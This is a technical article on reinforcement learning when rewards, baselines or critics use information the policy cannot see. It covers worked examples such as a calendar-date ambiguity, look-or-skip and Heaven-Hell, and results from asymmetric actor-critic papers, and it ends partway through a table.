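# Reward and value signals computed from information the policy cannot see

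## How hidden information enters a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a grader scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way.

Training signals are often computed using privileged information, the usual term for information that is never included in the model's own input. A robot learning in a simulator may receive only camera images, while the training software has the exact position of every object. A program grading a language model's solution to a mathematics problem has the correct answer, which the model was not given. Privileged information makes grading easier and more accurate, but the model will have to work without it, and the signal can reward or punish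 the model for things that could not be determined from its input. How much harm this does depends largely on where in the calculation the information enters.

### A courier and a calendar

Every morning, a courier drives into town and must choose between a bridge, which is sometimes shut, and a longer road. Her *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each route based on what she has seen. The *history* is everything she has seen and done so far that morning, such as the radio bulletin and the turns she has taken. The *state* is the full condition of the world, including whether the bridge is open, which she cannot see from the depot. Her *belief* is the probability of each possible state given the history, say 0.7 for "open" and 0.3 for "shut". The reward is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise.

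During training, a dispatcher uses a traffic map that the courier cannot see to forecast the courier's chance of arriving on time. The dispatcher acts as a *critic*, or value function, which predicts the reward still to come and is used only during training. If the forecast at the depot is 0.6 and the parcel arrives on time, earning a reward of 1, the trainer can credit the courier's choice with 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. The 0.6 is a *baseline*, and the difference is the *advantage*. The trainer can also assign credit before the parcel arrives. If the forecast rises to 0.9 after the courier's first turn, the trainer can immediately credit that turn with 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it uses the critic's later prediction in place of the actual reward.

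The same scheme applies to a language model. Suppose a user writes "put the meeting on 03/04 in my calendar". The policy is the model, each action is one token (a word or part of a word), and the history is the prompt plus the tokens the model has produced so far. The hidden part of the state is whether the user writes the month first, meaning 4 March, or the day first, meaning 3 April. A grader that has the user's intended date gives a reward of 1 if the model's date matches it and 0 otherwise.

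Beliefs change as the history grows. Kaelbling et al. (1998) give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A walker starts with equal belief in each of the three non-goal squares. It then tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west. If it does not find the goal, its belief is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After another step east without finding the goal, its belief is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The walker still cannot see its position directly, but its history has made the fourth square by far the most likely.

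### The policy gradient and its three openings

Most of the methods that follow estimate a policy gradient, the change to the policy's parameters that raises expected reward fastest. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic recipe, under the name REINFORCE. For a single decision it reads:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | h) ]

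Here J is the expected reward, R is the reward received, and π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h. The term ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely, and E is an average over many trials. In practice the algorithm samples an action, observes the reward, and takes a step that makes the action more likely, with a length proportional to the reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat a language model's whole response as one action. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the gradient of each token's log-probability is multiplied by the same R.

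With a baseline b, the factor R becomes R − b. In tasks with many steps, an estimate of future reward can also replace R before the episode ends.

Hidden information can enter a training signal through the final reward, the baseline, or a value or score that replaces the final reward at an intermediate step. The gradient is correct under different conditions in each case.

### When the reward depends on something hidden

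Write R(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s. The policy cannot see s, so the best it can do is learn from the average reward of each action after each history:

R(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

where b(s) is the belief, the probability of s after history h. Kaelbling et al. concede that the formula looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. It earns nothing of the sort. If the belief is correct, b(s) is the true frequency of s among all occasions with that history, and the sum is the true expected reward. A grader that looks up s and pays R(s, a) draws one sample from this average. The sample is noisy but unbiased, which means that its errors cancel over many trials. Williams's theorem already covers this, since it allows the reward to be random even for a fixed input and output. To the policy, a hidden state is one more source of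 that randomness.

To measure the noise in the calendar case, suppose the hidden bit is 1 when the user writes the month first, which happens with probability 0.7. The answer "4 March" then earns 0.7 on average, and "3 April" earns 0.3. Suppose also that the policy has one parameter, p, the probability that it answers "4 March". Expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. The true gradient is 0.4, so training should raise p.

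At p = 0.5 the direction term is +2 for "4 March" and −2 for "3 April". A single trial gives an estimate of +2 with probability 0.35 (the policy answers "4 March" and is right), −2 with probability 0.15 (it answers "3 April" and is right), and 0 with probability 0.5 (it is wrong and gets no reward). The average is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4, the correct value, although about one trial in seven pushes the policy the wrong way. With enough trials, p rises to 1 and the policy always answers "4 March". Its average reward is then 0.7, the highest possible for a policy that chooses between these two answers without seeing the bit. Answering "4 March" 70% of the time, to match the odds, would give an average reward of only 0.58.

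The average here is over all prompts that look alike to the policy. If the training set repeats a recognisable prompt with the same stored date each time, the policy can memorise the date, and the bit is no longer hidden for that prompt.

### Baselines and the independence condition

A baseline makes the estimates less noisy. In the calendar case at p = 0.5, subtracting the average reward of 0.5 makes each estimate either +1 (with probability 0.7) or −1 (with probability 0.3). The mean is still 0.4, but the variance falls from 1.84 to 0.84.

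The baseline may itself use privileged information z, provided that z is independent of the action once the history is known. The proof takes two lines. For a fixed history h, independence lets the average of the product split into a product of averages:

E[ b(h, z) · ∇ log π(a | h) ] = E[ b(h, z) ] · E[ ∇ log π(a | h) ]

E[ ∇ log π(a | h) ] = Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0

The second line holds because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, and a constant has no gradient. So any baseline's contribution averages to zero, however badly it predicts.

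Williams stated the condition for his own baselines in 1992: they must not depend on the action chosen. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, proved it for information about the future, which the policy cannot have. Their policy sends each arriving job to one of two servers and sees only the length of the queues. If a burst of large jobs follows, a sensible choice looks bad. The burst would have come whichever server the policy had picked, so a baseline may use the whole recorded sequence of later arrivals. In their test this cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the final reward by 33% compared with an ordinary baseline.

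Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as separating skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Plain REINFORCE would strengthen everything Alice did. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would have predicted the win, so Alice's play gets almost no credit. Using Megan's skill in the baseline is legitimate because Alice did nothing to cause it. They list real systems that rely on the same argument, including critics that use the full state of a simulator and a StarCraft II critic that used the opponent's private observations.

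The argument fails when z contains information about the action. In the extreme case, the baseline predicts the reward perfectly, so R − b is zero on every trial and there is no training signal. Less extreme leaks can reverse the signal. Suppose a critic is given the date the policy chose, and predicts b(March) for one answer and b(April) for the other. In the calendar case, the average gradient estimate is then 0.4 − (b(March) − b(April)). Correct predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 make it zero. An overconfident critic that predicts 0.9 and 0.2 makes it −0.3, so training moves the policy towards the worse answer.

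For language models, *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) allows the baseline to use a fixed reference answer, but not later tokens of the same response, the response's reward, or any later feedback the response causes. The paper adds that independence is sufficient for an unbiased gradient but not strictly necessary.

Hidden information from one response can also be used in the baseline for another. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, predict reward from the model's internal activity during a response. Using that prediction as the baseline for the same response would bias its gradient, so they sample two independent responses to each prompt and use the prediction from each as the baseline for the other.

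### The group average

The most common baseline for language models uses no critic. Group-relative training, or GRPO, samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits this division because it gives some prompts more weight than others. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after GRPO succeeded in DeepSeek-R1, though interest in critics has since revived.

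The group average breaks the independence condition because it includes each response's own reward. In a group of G responses, that reward makes up 1/G of the average, which only shortens the gradient by the same fraction. Han and Hu show that, without division by the standard deviation, the result equals (G − 1)/G times the unbiased "leave-one-out" estimate, which averages only the other responses' rewards. A slightly larger step size makes up for the difference. With G = 1, the factor is zero because the baseline equals the reward.

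Sampling more responses to one prompt does not average out the hidden state they share. Suppose six of eight responses to the calendar prompt answer "4 March", but the user meant 3 April. The average reward is 0.25, so the six get −0.25 each, the other two get +0.75 each, and the update favours April. Sampling eighty responses would not help, because all of them would be scored against the same user's meaning. Only other prompts of the same kind can correct the error, because in seven out of ten of them the user means 4 March. Choi and colleagues show more generally that, for a fixed total number of responses and a fixed baseline, drawing more of them from the same prompt never lowers the variance of the gradient and can raise it.

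### Values that replace the reward

Bootstrapping is more delicate. In its simplest form the algorithm credits an action with

r + V(h′) − V(h)

where r is any reward received at once, V(h) is the critic's prediction before the action and V(h′) its prediction afterwards (leaving out any discount on later rewards). The last term is a baseline, and errors in it only add noise. The prediction V(h′) is another matter, because h′ contains the action and its consequences. The independence argument cannot remove an error there, so the error goes straight into the gradient.

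A privileged critic gives an unbiased training signal if its predictions, averaged over the belief about the hidden state, equal the true expected future reward for the history. Baisero and Amato (2022) prove in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the exact value function of the history and state together meets this condition, but that a value function of the state alone generally does not. A trained critic only approximates either function, so it still has approximation errors.

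Developers accept some of this bias because bootstrapping usually lowers variance, often by a lot. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls the mixture. At λ = 1 the algorithm uses only the rewards actually obtained, and at lower values it relies more on the critic. Wei and colleagues point out that a larger batch of trials reduces variance but not bias. More data can therefore make a noisy reward harmless, but not a systematically wrong intermediate value. The same is true of a score that a judge or another model assigns to a single turn or token. Unless such scores average to the reward that the action actually leads to, training optimizes for a different goal.

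### What the policy could work out, and what it could not

So far, "hidden" has covered two different situations. In one, the policy isn't shown the information, but the prompt fully determines it. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the policy can't see the grader's stored answer, 408, but a capable enough policy could work it out and earn the full reward of 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) similarly notes that because the prompt determines the reference answer, showing that answer to a critic doesn't change the ideal prediction and only makes it easier to learn.

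Nothing in the prompt determines the user's date convention, so the policy can't work it out by reasoning. Its average reward can't rise above 0.7 until it gets more information. The grader gives a 0 both for a wrong product, which is a mistake the policy can learn to avoid, and for a reasonable guess about the date that turns out to be wrong, which is bad luck.

Which of the two applies depends on the policy's ability. Even if a theorem follows from the axioms in the prompt, a small model that cannot find the proof is in much the same position as one that must guess a date, at least until training improves it.

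### An exact gradient of the wrong reward

Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, whatever reward the grader supplies. The proof does not establish that the reward is sensible. This is easy to overlook when the grader has privileged information, because a grader with access to the right answer seems faultless.

A third possible reply to the calendar request is "03/04 could mean 4 March or 3 April, so I have pencilled in both." Many users would prefer this to a confident error. A grader that requires an exact match with one stored date gives this reply a reward of 0, while the answer "4 March" averages 0.7. The gradient is unbiased, and it trains the policy to guess without mentioning its doubt. A better critic or a larger batch would only make the policy learn this faster. If the grader instead gave 0.8 to a reply that names both dates, the same algorithm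 would teach the policy to name both.

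## A critic that sees the simulator's state

The best-known use of a privileged critic comes from robotics. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation for a robot arm that had to pick up a block, push it forward or move it to a target position. On the real robot, the policy would have only images from a colour and depth camera, so it received rendered images during training too. The critic received the positions and velocities of the block and the arm's joints directly from the simulator, instead of images. Papers in this field often call the policy the "actor", and a method is an *asymmetric actor-critic* if the critic receives information that the policy does not.

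Reward is hard to predict from images. In the simplest of the simulated tasks, moving a dot around a plane, the state consisted of four numbers and the image of 30,000. A critic that works from images has to learn to locate the dot before it can learn how much each location is worth, and it gets little help because the only reward is a 1 for being close enough to the goal. A critic that works from the state doesn't have to learn to locate the dot.

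In simulation, the state critic produced better policies than a critic that worked from images. On the real arm, its policies succeeded in all five attempts at each of the three tasks, with no training on real-world data. The policies trained with an image critic failed all fifteen attempts, and the better of two methods for imitating an expert that could see the state succeeded in three. Five attempts per task is few, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

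Baisero and Amato later pointed out that these tasks were unusually well suited to a state critic, because each image showed almost the whole workspace unobstructed and so held nearly the same information as the state, in a different form. Pinto and colleagues had even let the policy set the dot's velocity directly, because a single still image cannot show velocity and the policy had no memory to infer it from. The critic's input was easier to use than the policy's, but it contained almost nothing that the policy could not see. The robot results therefore leave open what happens when the policy lacks important information and has to seek it out.

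### Look or skip

A small example shows what can go wrong. A prize is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The agent first either looks, which reveals the door with the prize but subtracts 0.1 from its reward, or skips, which does neither. It then opens one door and receives 1 if the prize is there. Suppose the policy currently looks half the time, always opens the door with the prize after looking, and guesses after skipping. Looking yields 0.9 and skipping yields 0.5 on average, so training should make looking more common.

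The simulator's state records which door hides the prize and how many moves the agent has made. It does not record whether the agent looked, because looking changes what the agent remembers but nothing in the room.

Now train a critic on the state alone until its predictions are perfect. At the start it predicts 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. After the first move, half of the agents in any given state know the door and will earn 1, while the other half will guess and earn 0.5 on average, so the critic predicts 0.75. It makes the same prediction whether or not this particular agent looked. The one-step credit, r + V(s′) − V(s), is then:

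look: −0.1 + 0.75 − 0.7 = −0.05

skip: 0 + 0.75 − 0.7 = +0.05

Both credits have the wrong sign. The true advantage of looking is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, and that of skipping is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The error persists as the policy changes because the critic always gives the same value after either move, so the two credits always differ by exactly the penalty for looking. The estimated gradient with respect to p, the probability of looking, is −0.1 at every p, while the true gradient is +0.4. Training therefore drives p to zero, and the agent guesses for a return of 0.5 instead of looking for 0.9. A larger batch or a longer-trained critic would not help, since the critic's predictions are already exact averages.

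A critic that receives the agent's history as well as the state can distinguish the two cases. It predicts 0.7 at the start, 1 after looking and 0.5 after skipping. The credit for looking becomes −0.1 + 1 − 0.7 = +0.2, and the credit for skipping becomes 0 + 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

We can also get the right answer without changing the state critic, by waiting until the episode ends and subtracting the critic's 0.7, as a baseline, from the total reward the agent earned. An agent that looked always earned 0.9, so it gets +0.2. An agent that skipped looking gets +0.3 if it guessed right and −0.7 if it guessed wrong, an average of −0.2.

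| First move | True advantage | State critic, one step | History-state critic, one step | Full reward minus state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | +0.2 | −0.05 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Skip | −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 on average |

The problem comes from bootstrapping, where the state critic's estimate of 0.75 replaces a reward that would have been 1 for one agent and 0.5 on average for the other. The critic's estimate of 0.7 does no harm when the trainer subtracts it from a real reward.

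Algorithms that mix the two approaches using the parameter λ credit looking with −0.05 + 0.25λ in this example. The 0.25 is the amount by which an agent that looked beats the critic's prediction when it opens the door, and λ sets how much of that reaches the first move. The sign is correct whenever λ is above 0.2, and at λ = 0.95 the credit is about 0.19, close to the true value. A high λ therefore gives decent protection when information pays off soon, but the protection weakens considerably with delay. If the agent opens the door k moves after looking, the factor λ becomes λᵏ, and at λ = 0.95 the credit for looking turns negative once k reaches 32.

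Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, had already given general rules that explain this difference. A value that stands in for later reward has to meet a stricter condition than a baseline does. Roughly, its inputs must capture every route by which earlier events affect that reward. In the example, looking affects the reward through the agent's memory, which the simulator's state leaves out. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, put extra information only into the baseline, where the stricter condition doesn't apply. In one of their tasks, a robot must insert a peg without seeing it.

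### The value of a state

Baisero and Amato analysed the general case, where the policy has memory and the critic sees only the state. One of their test tasks, Heaven-Hell, adds some walking to look-or-skip. An agent in a corridor comes to a fork, where one branch leads to heaven (reward +1) and the other to hell (reward −1). A priest at a third dead end can tell it which is which. The state consists of the agent's position and the position of heaven. In their slides on the work, they explain that the value of being at the fork should be high if the agent has visited the priest and low if it has not, but a state critic cannot distinguish these histories.

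Their first objection is that V(s), the value of a state, may not even be a definite quantity. To predict reward from a state, one has to know what the agent will do there:

Pr(a | s) = Σₕ Pr(h | s) π(a | h)

The policy gives π(a | h), but Pr(h | s), the probability that the agent has history h given that it is in state s, depends on the time step, which V(s) does not specify. For example, a history of three moves can only occur at step three. Early in an episode, an agent at the fork has had no time to visit the priest, but later it may well have done so. Without a time step, there is therefore no single probability that an agent at the fork has seen the priest. A neural network will still output a number for the fork, but Baisero and Amato argue that it has no fixed target to converge to, and that its predictions will keep drifting with the contents of recent batches.

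This objection is valid but the less serious of the two, because it can be settled by convention. The critic could receive the time step along with the state, but it would then have to learn how values vary from step to step. Alternatively, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) weights each history by how often it occurs together with the state over a whole episode, with later steps counting less. This weighting makes V(s) well defined for any policy, but not necessarily correct.

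The second objection is that a state critic generally fails the condition for an unbiased signal, which here reads:

V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(s)

Baisero and Amato disprove this by considering two histories that lead to the same belief but after which the policy behaves differently. The future reward then generally differs between the two histories, and so does the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side is the same for both because it depends only on the belief, so the equation must fail for at least one of them.

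Such pairs are common. In another of their tasks, an agent exploring four rooms can turn on the spot four times to the left or four times to the right. Either way it ends up facing the same direction and has seen the same things, but a half-trained network may well act differently in the two cases.

A state critic can be wrong even for a well-behaved policy, one that acts only on its belief. This happens in look-or-skip because the critic averages over agents that are in the same state but hold different beliefs. The state in look-or-skip includes the time step, so the example also shows that a state value with a time stamp can be biased, a question Baisero and Amato left open in their appendix.

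Baisero and Amato show that V(s) can be biased even when the policy has no memory and responds only to its latest observation. This holds even if the observation depends only on the current state, which makes V(s) well defined without any special convention. Their example is a world that is permanently either good or bad, with equal probability. In the good world the signal is always "good", and in the bad world it is "good" or "bad" at random. The policy repeats the latest signal and earns 1 whenever it chooses "good", so it averages 1 per step in the good world and 0.5 in the bad one. After a single "good" signal, the probability of being in the good world is 2/3, so the state values average out to 5/6 per step, including the present one. But the agent has just seen "good", so it is certain to choose "good" and earn 1 now. The state-based estimate is too low by exactly 1/6, because it averages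 over the signals the agent might have received, even though the agent has already received one.

The state critic is sound if each observation corresponds to exactly one state, each state corresponds to exactly one observation, and the policy uses only the latest observation. The state then determines what the agent will do, so there is nothing left to average over. Pinto and colleagues' robot very nearly meets these conditions. Baisero and Amato call such a problem a fully observable one in disguise. They also expect a state critic to help in practice when a task is only slightly short of fully observable.

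### Giving the critic the history as well

They fix this by training a critic V(h, s) that receives both the history and the state. The policy acts only on the history, so the history determines what the agent will do next, while the state determines how the world will respond.

The proof that this removes the bias has three steps (again leaving out any discount on later rewards).

First, the value of a history is the average of the history-state values over the belief:

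V(h) = Σₛ b(s) V(h, s)

The expected reward after history h is the average of the expected rewards after h in each possible state, weighted by the probability of that state given h. The corresponding equation for V(s) failed because V(s) also averages over agents with other histories, whereas here the history is fixed.

Next, the same holds for the value of an action. Let Q(h, s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a and then following the policy:

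Q(h, s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ V(h′, s′) ]

where h′ is the history extended by the action and the next observation, and s′ is the next state. Averaged over the belief, R(s, a) becomes R(h, a), the expected immediate reward. By the first step, applied to h′, the remaining term becomes the expected value of V(h′). Together these make up Q(h, a), the true value of the action after that history.

Finally, the policy gradient for a task with many steps is:

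∇J = E[ Σₜ Q(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Replace Q(hₜ, aₜ) with the average of Q(hₜ, s, aₜ) over the belief. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) does not depend on the state, and the action reveals nothing about the state beyond what the history already does, so the averaging can move outside the product:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Q(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Baisero and Amato call this the asymmetric policy gradient theorem. It means that a trainer can use the value for the true state at each step, and the gradient will still be correct on average.

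The argument does not require the critic to have the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can instead use any privileged signal that depends on the state. In their experiments, critics given well-chosen partial signals matched or beat critics given the full state. This matters for systems whose full state nobody can write down.

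The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient from an exact history-state critic is at least as noisy as the gradient from an exact history-only critic, because the values now vary with a state that the policy cannot see. Any advantage must come from another source, most obviously that the critic is easier to train. *Role of State in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, 2025) still described the mechanism as not well understood, although bounds on the error after a finite amount of training explain part of it.

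### Eight navigation tasks

Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks that require the agent to gather information, remember it, or both. To check this, they also trained policies that could recall only the last two or four steps, and these did poorly on most of the tasks. They tuned each method separately on each task, trying 45 combinations of settings with 20 runs each, or about 36,000 runs in total.

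| Task | What the agent must find out or remember | History critic | State critic | History-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | Which exit leads to heaven | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Shopping (two sizes) | Where an item is | Succeeds | Learns slowly, ends with a worse policy | Best of the three |
| Car-Flag | Which of two flags is the good one | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
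| Cleaner | Which parts of a maze are already clean | Succeeds | Improves, then collapses | Succeeds |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | The colour of a beacon, which marks the right exit | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The Shopping tasks are the most similar to look-or-skip. The agent loses 1 for moving, 2 for asking where the item is, and 5 for trying to buy in the wrong place, and gains 10 for buying in the right one. Asking moves neither the agent nor the item, so the state doesn't change. Apart from discounting, a state critic's one-step credit for asking is therefore always −2, however useful the answer is. Unsurprisingly, policies trained this way ended up worse.

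In Heaven-Hell, only the history-state critic led to a solution. The larger version has just 36 states, but it is difficult because the agent has to walk to the priest to learn where heaven is, remember the answer on the way back, and only then collect a reward. Baisero and Amato recorded each critic's predictions at the fork during training, with heaven on the left or the right and the priest visited or not. The state critic gave the same values whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The history critic could not distinguish the two positions of heaven when the agent had not visited the priest. The history-state critic could give a different value in each of the four cases, and its value for the fork was higher after a visit, which is the signal an agent needs to learn that visiting the priest is worthwhile.

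Car-Flag is the exception. A car on a line must reach the good flag and avoid the bad one, and passing near a third flag shows which is which. The task resembles Heaven-Hell, yet the state critic did as well as the history-state critic, and the history critic failed. This may be because the car's position and velocity reveal much of its history. A car speeding towards the good flag, for example, has probably already passed the third flag. If so, the state gave the critic an unintended, rough record of what the agent had observed.

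These environments are small and were chosen to be hard for a critic that ignores history. Every method also bootstrapped after a single step, which is where a biased critic harms training most. The results are good evidence that the bias can ruin training, but weaker evidence of how often it does so in systems that use a high λ.

### Teams and games

State critics spread furthest in the training of teams of agents. Each agent has to act on its own observations, but during training a central critic can read the state of the whole game. Two methods, COMA and MADDPG, made this popular from 2017 onwards. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained agents with a "centralized omniscient value function", which had access to everything in the environment, including whatever an agent couldn't see. Agents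 trained this way learned to build forts and use ramps.

Lyu and colleagues later extended the single-agent results to teams and proved that critics that see only the state can bias the gradient, while critics that see the state and all the agents' histories do not. They illustrate the bias with Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents face two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Listening tells each agent the tiger's location with 85% accuracy. The pair receives a reward of −2 for listening, 20 if both open the safe door, and −100 if they open different doors. If the agents always listen twice and then each open the door that seems safer, the true value of starting to listen is −16.175, but the value computed from the state alone is −18.175.

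The difference of 2 is the penalty for one listen that never happens. The agents spend two of every three steps listening, so from the state alone the chance that they will listen next appears to be 2/3 at every step, which gives an average of three listens instead of two. The error is much larger once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. They can then be 99.9% sure of its position and can expect almost 20 from opening the other door, but the state-based value of listening is still −18.175. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, concludes that critics of this kind are "incorrect and could be arbitrarily bad" in partially observable environments.

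Few people noticed the state critic's bias, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of combat scenarios, each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a certain range. Units further away seldom affect what it should do, so it rarely needs to remember anything, and the bias is small. State critics did best in most of the scenarios they tested, probably because a compact state is easier to learn from than a long history full of redundant detail. In a predator-and-prey task the history-state critic did better, and the state critic seemed to settle on a worse policy. The bias helped in one task, where two agents could push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or a far one for 100. Agents trained with the state critic learned to reach the far target, while those trained with unbiased critics settled for the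 near one. This was luck, because the bias does not favour better solutions in general.

Removing a critic's bias does not ensure that the policy benefits from everything the critic has learned. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice. They gain 11 if both choose the first action, lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and gain 5 if both choose the third. A central critic can learn the whole payoff table, including the 11, but each agent's gradient averages over its partner's actual choices. If the partner chooses at random, the first action loses about 6.3 on average, while the third gains about 1.7 for one agent and 3.7 for the other. Lyu and colleagues found that agents trained with the central critic settled on the third action and a reward of 5, as did agents whose critics saw only their own choices, while a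 single controller choosing both actions learned to get 11.

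## Why an unbiased privileged critic can speed up learning

If critics were exact, adding the state to a history critic would leave the average gradient unchanged and could only make the gradient estimates noisier. Real critics start from random parameters and learn from the same episodes as the policy, so any advantage from adding the state must come from how quickly and accurately the critic learns.

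### Information or feature

Baisero and Amato consider two explanations and reject the more obvious one, which they call "state as information". It holds that the state contains facts missing from the history, so the policy can learn more from values based on the state. Their first reason for rejecting it is that the policy gradient requires the value of the history, averaged over everything the policy cannot see, and no other value is more informative for that purpose. The second is that their proof uses only the fact that the true state is a random draw from the belief. A trainer could replace the true state with another draw from the same belief, and an exact critic's values would have the same mean and variance.

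Baisero and Amato prefer to see the state as a feature, which makes the history-state critic a history critic with a helpful extra input. A history critic has to learn to summarise a long record of observations before it can learn what each situation is worth. The belief would be an excellent summary because it keeps everything in the history that matters for acting optimally. They conjecture that a state drawn from the belief works as a noisy stand-in for it.

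The argument that the true state can be replaced with a randomly drawn one works for a critic that is already exact, but not for one in training. Suppose an agent always opens the left of two doors, and the prize is equally likely to be behind either. A critic that receives the true state can learn that the agent earns 1 when the prize is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. If the critic is trained on a randomly drawn state instead, that state is unrelated to the episode's reward, so the critic gets an even mixture of ones and zeros for both inputs and learns 0.5 for each.

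The true state therefore does carry information that helps to train the critic, even though the policy gradient doesn't need it. Ebi and colleagues express this with a standard inequality:

E[ Var(G | h, i) ] ≤ Var(G | h)

Here G is the reward from this point on, and i is the privileged signal. On average, the reward varies less once the signal is known, so the critic's targets can be less noisy. They add that this doesn't always make the value function easier to learn, because the critic also has more distinct values to represent.

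### When memory merges different situations

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) identifies a more specific benefit. Because a history grows without limit, practical policies act on a compressed version of it, such as the last few observations or a recurrent network's memory. The paper calls this compressed version the *agent state*, z. *Aliasing* occurs when two histories that imply different beliefs lead to the same agent state.

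Their example has two doors, one leading to a room with treasure and the other to a room with a tiger. Outside, the agent can see which door it is facing and can either swap to the other door or enter. Inside, it is dark, and the agent stays forever, earning 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger room. An episode is equally likely to start at either door or in either room. The agent state is just the latest observation, so it is "dark" in both rooms.

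Suppose the agent always enters and the discount γ is 0.9 per step. The treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger room 0. A critic that sees only the agent state learns a value of 5 for "dark", the average of the two rooms. If it bootstraps after one step, it values each door at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because both doors lead to "dark".

| Situation | True value | Critic with agent state only | Critic with state and agent state |
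|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the treasure door | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Facing the tiger door | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| In the dark | 10 or 0, depending on the room | 5 | 10 or 0, depending on the room |

If the agent tries swapping away from the tiger door, the correct one-step credit is 0.9 × 9 − 0 = +8.1, but the critic without the state gives 0.9 × 4.5 − 4.5 = −0.45. This critic gives a credit of 0 for entering the tiger's room, so its error would make training favour entering over swapping.

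In this example, the policy needs only the latest observation. The best possible agent swaps at the tiger door and enters at the treasure door, without remembering anything. A memory that is good enough for acting can therefore still be too poor for a critic that bootstraps. Bootstrapping later helps, as it did with the state critic. If the critic bootstrapped after 20 steps instead of one, the learned values of the two doors would be about 8.4 and 0.6.

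### The two learning rules

Lambrechts and colleagues compare a *symmetric* critic, which receives the same agent state as the policy, with an *asymmetric* one, which also receives the true state. Both predict the action value Q and bootstrap after collecting m rewards:

Symmetric: Q(z, a) ← r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ₋₁ + γᵐ Q(zₘ, aₘ)

Asymmetric: Q(s, z, a) ← r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ₋₁ + γᵐ Q(sₘ, zₘ, aₘ)

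The arrow means the trainer moves the prediction on the left towards the target on the right. The asymmetric rule has the correct values as its only stable solution, but the symmetric rule generally does not.

Bootstrapping assumes the critic's input is *Markovian*, meaning that once you know the present input, earlier inputs don't help you predict the future. The pair of state and agent state has this property because the probabilities of the reward and the next pair depend only on the current pair. The agent state sets the probability of each action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of each reward and next state, and the next state determines the probability of each observation. The action, the observation and the old agent state then determine the new agent state.

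The agent state alone lacks this property, because what happens next also depends on the hidden state, and earlier agent states may contain information about that hidden state. In the example, "dark" after the treasure door leads to a very different future from "dark" after the tiger door. When the symmetric critic bootstraps from "dark", it loses the information about which door came before.

A critic that sees only the state is biased because it gives the same value to agents that are in the same state but have different memories. A critic that sees only the agent state similarly gives one value to all the states of the world that share that agent state.

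### What the finite-time bound contains

Lambrechts and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far training can fall short after a finite number of updates. Leaving out a few technical details, it reads:

(1 − γ) × shortfall ≤ ε_nac + 2ε_inf + C(ε_actor + 2ε_grad + 2√6 ε_critic)

The shortfall is the expected gap between the best policy that uses this agent state and the best policy found during training. C measures how much more often the best policy visits some situations than the policies in training do. The critic's error, ε_critic, is the sum of the first four terms in the table, averaged over training.

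| Error term | Source of the error | Symmetric critic | Asymmetric critic |
|---|---|---|---|
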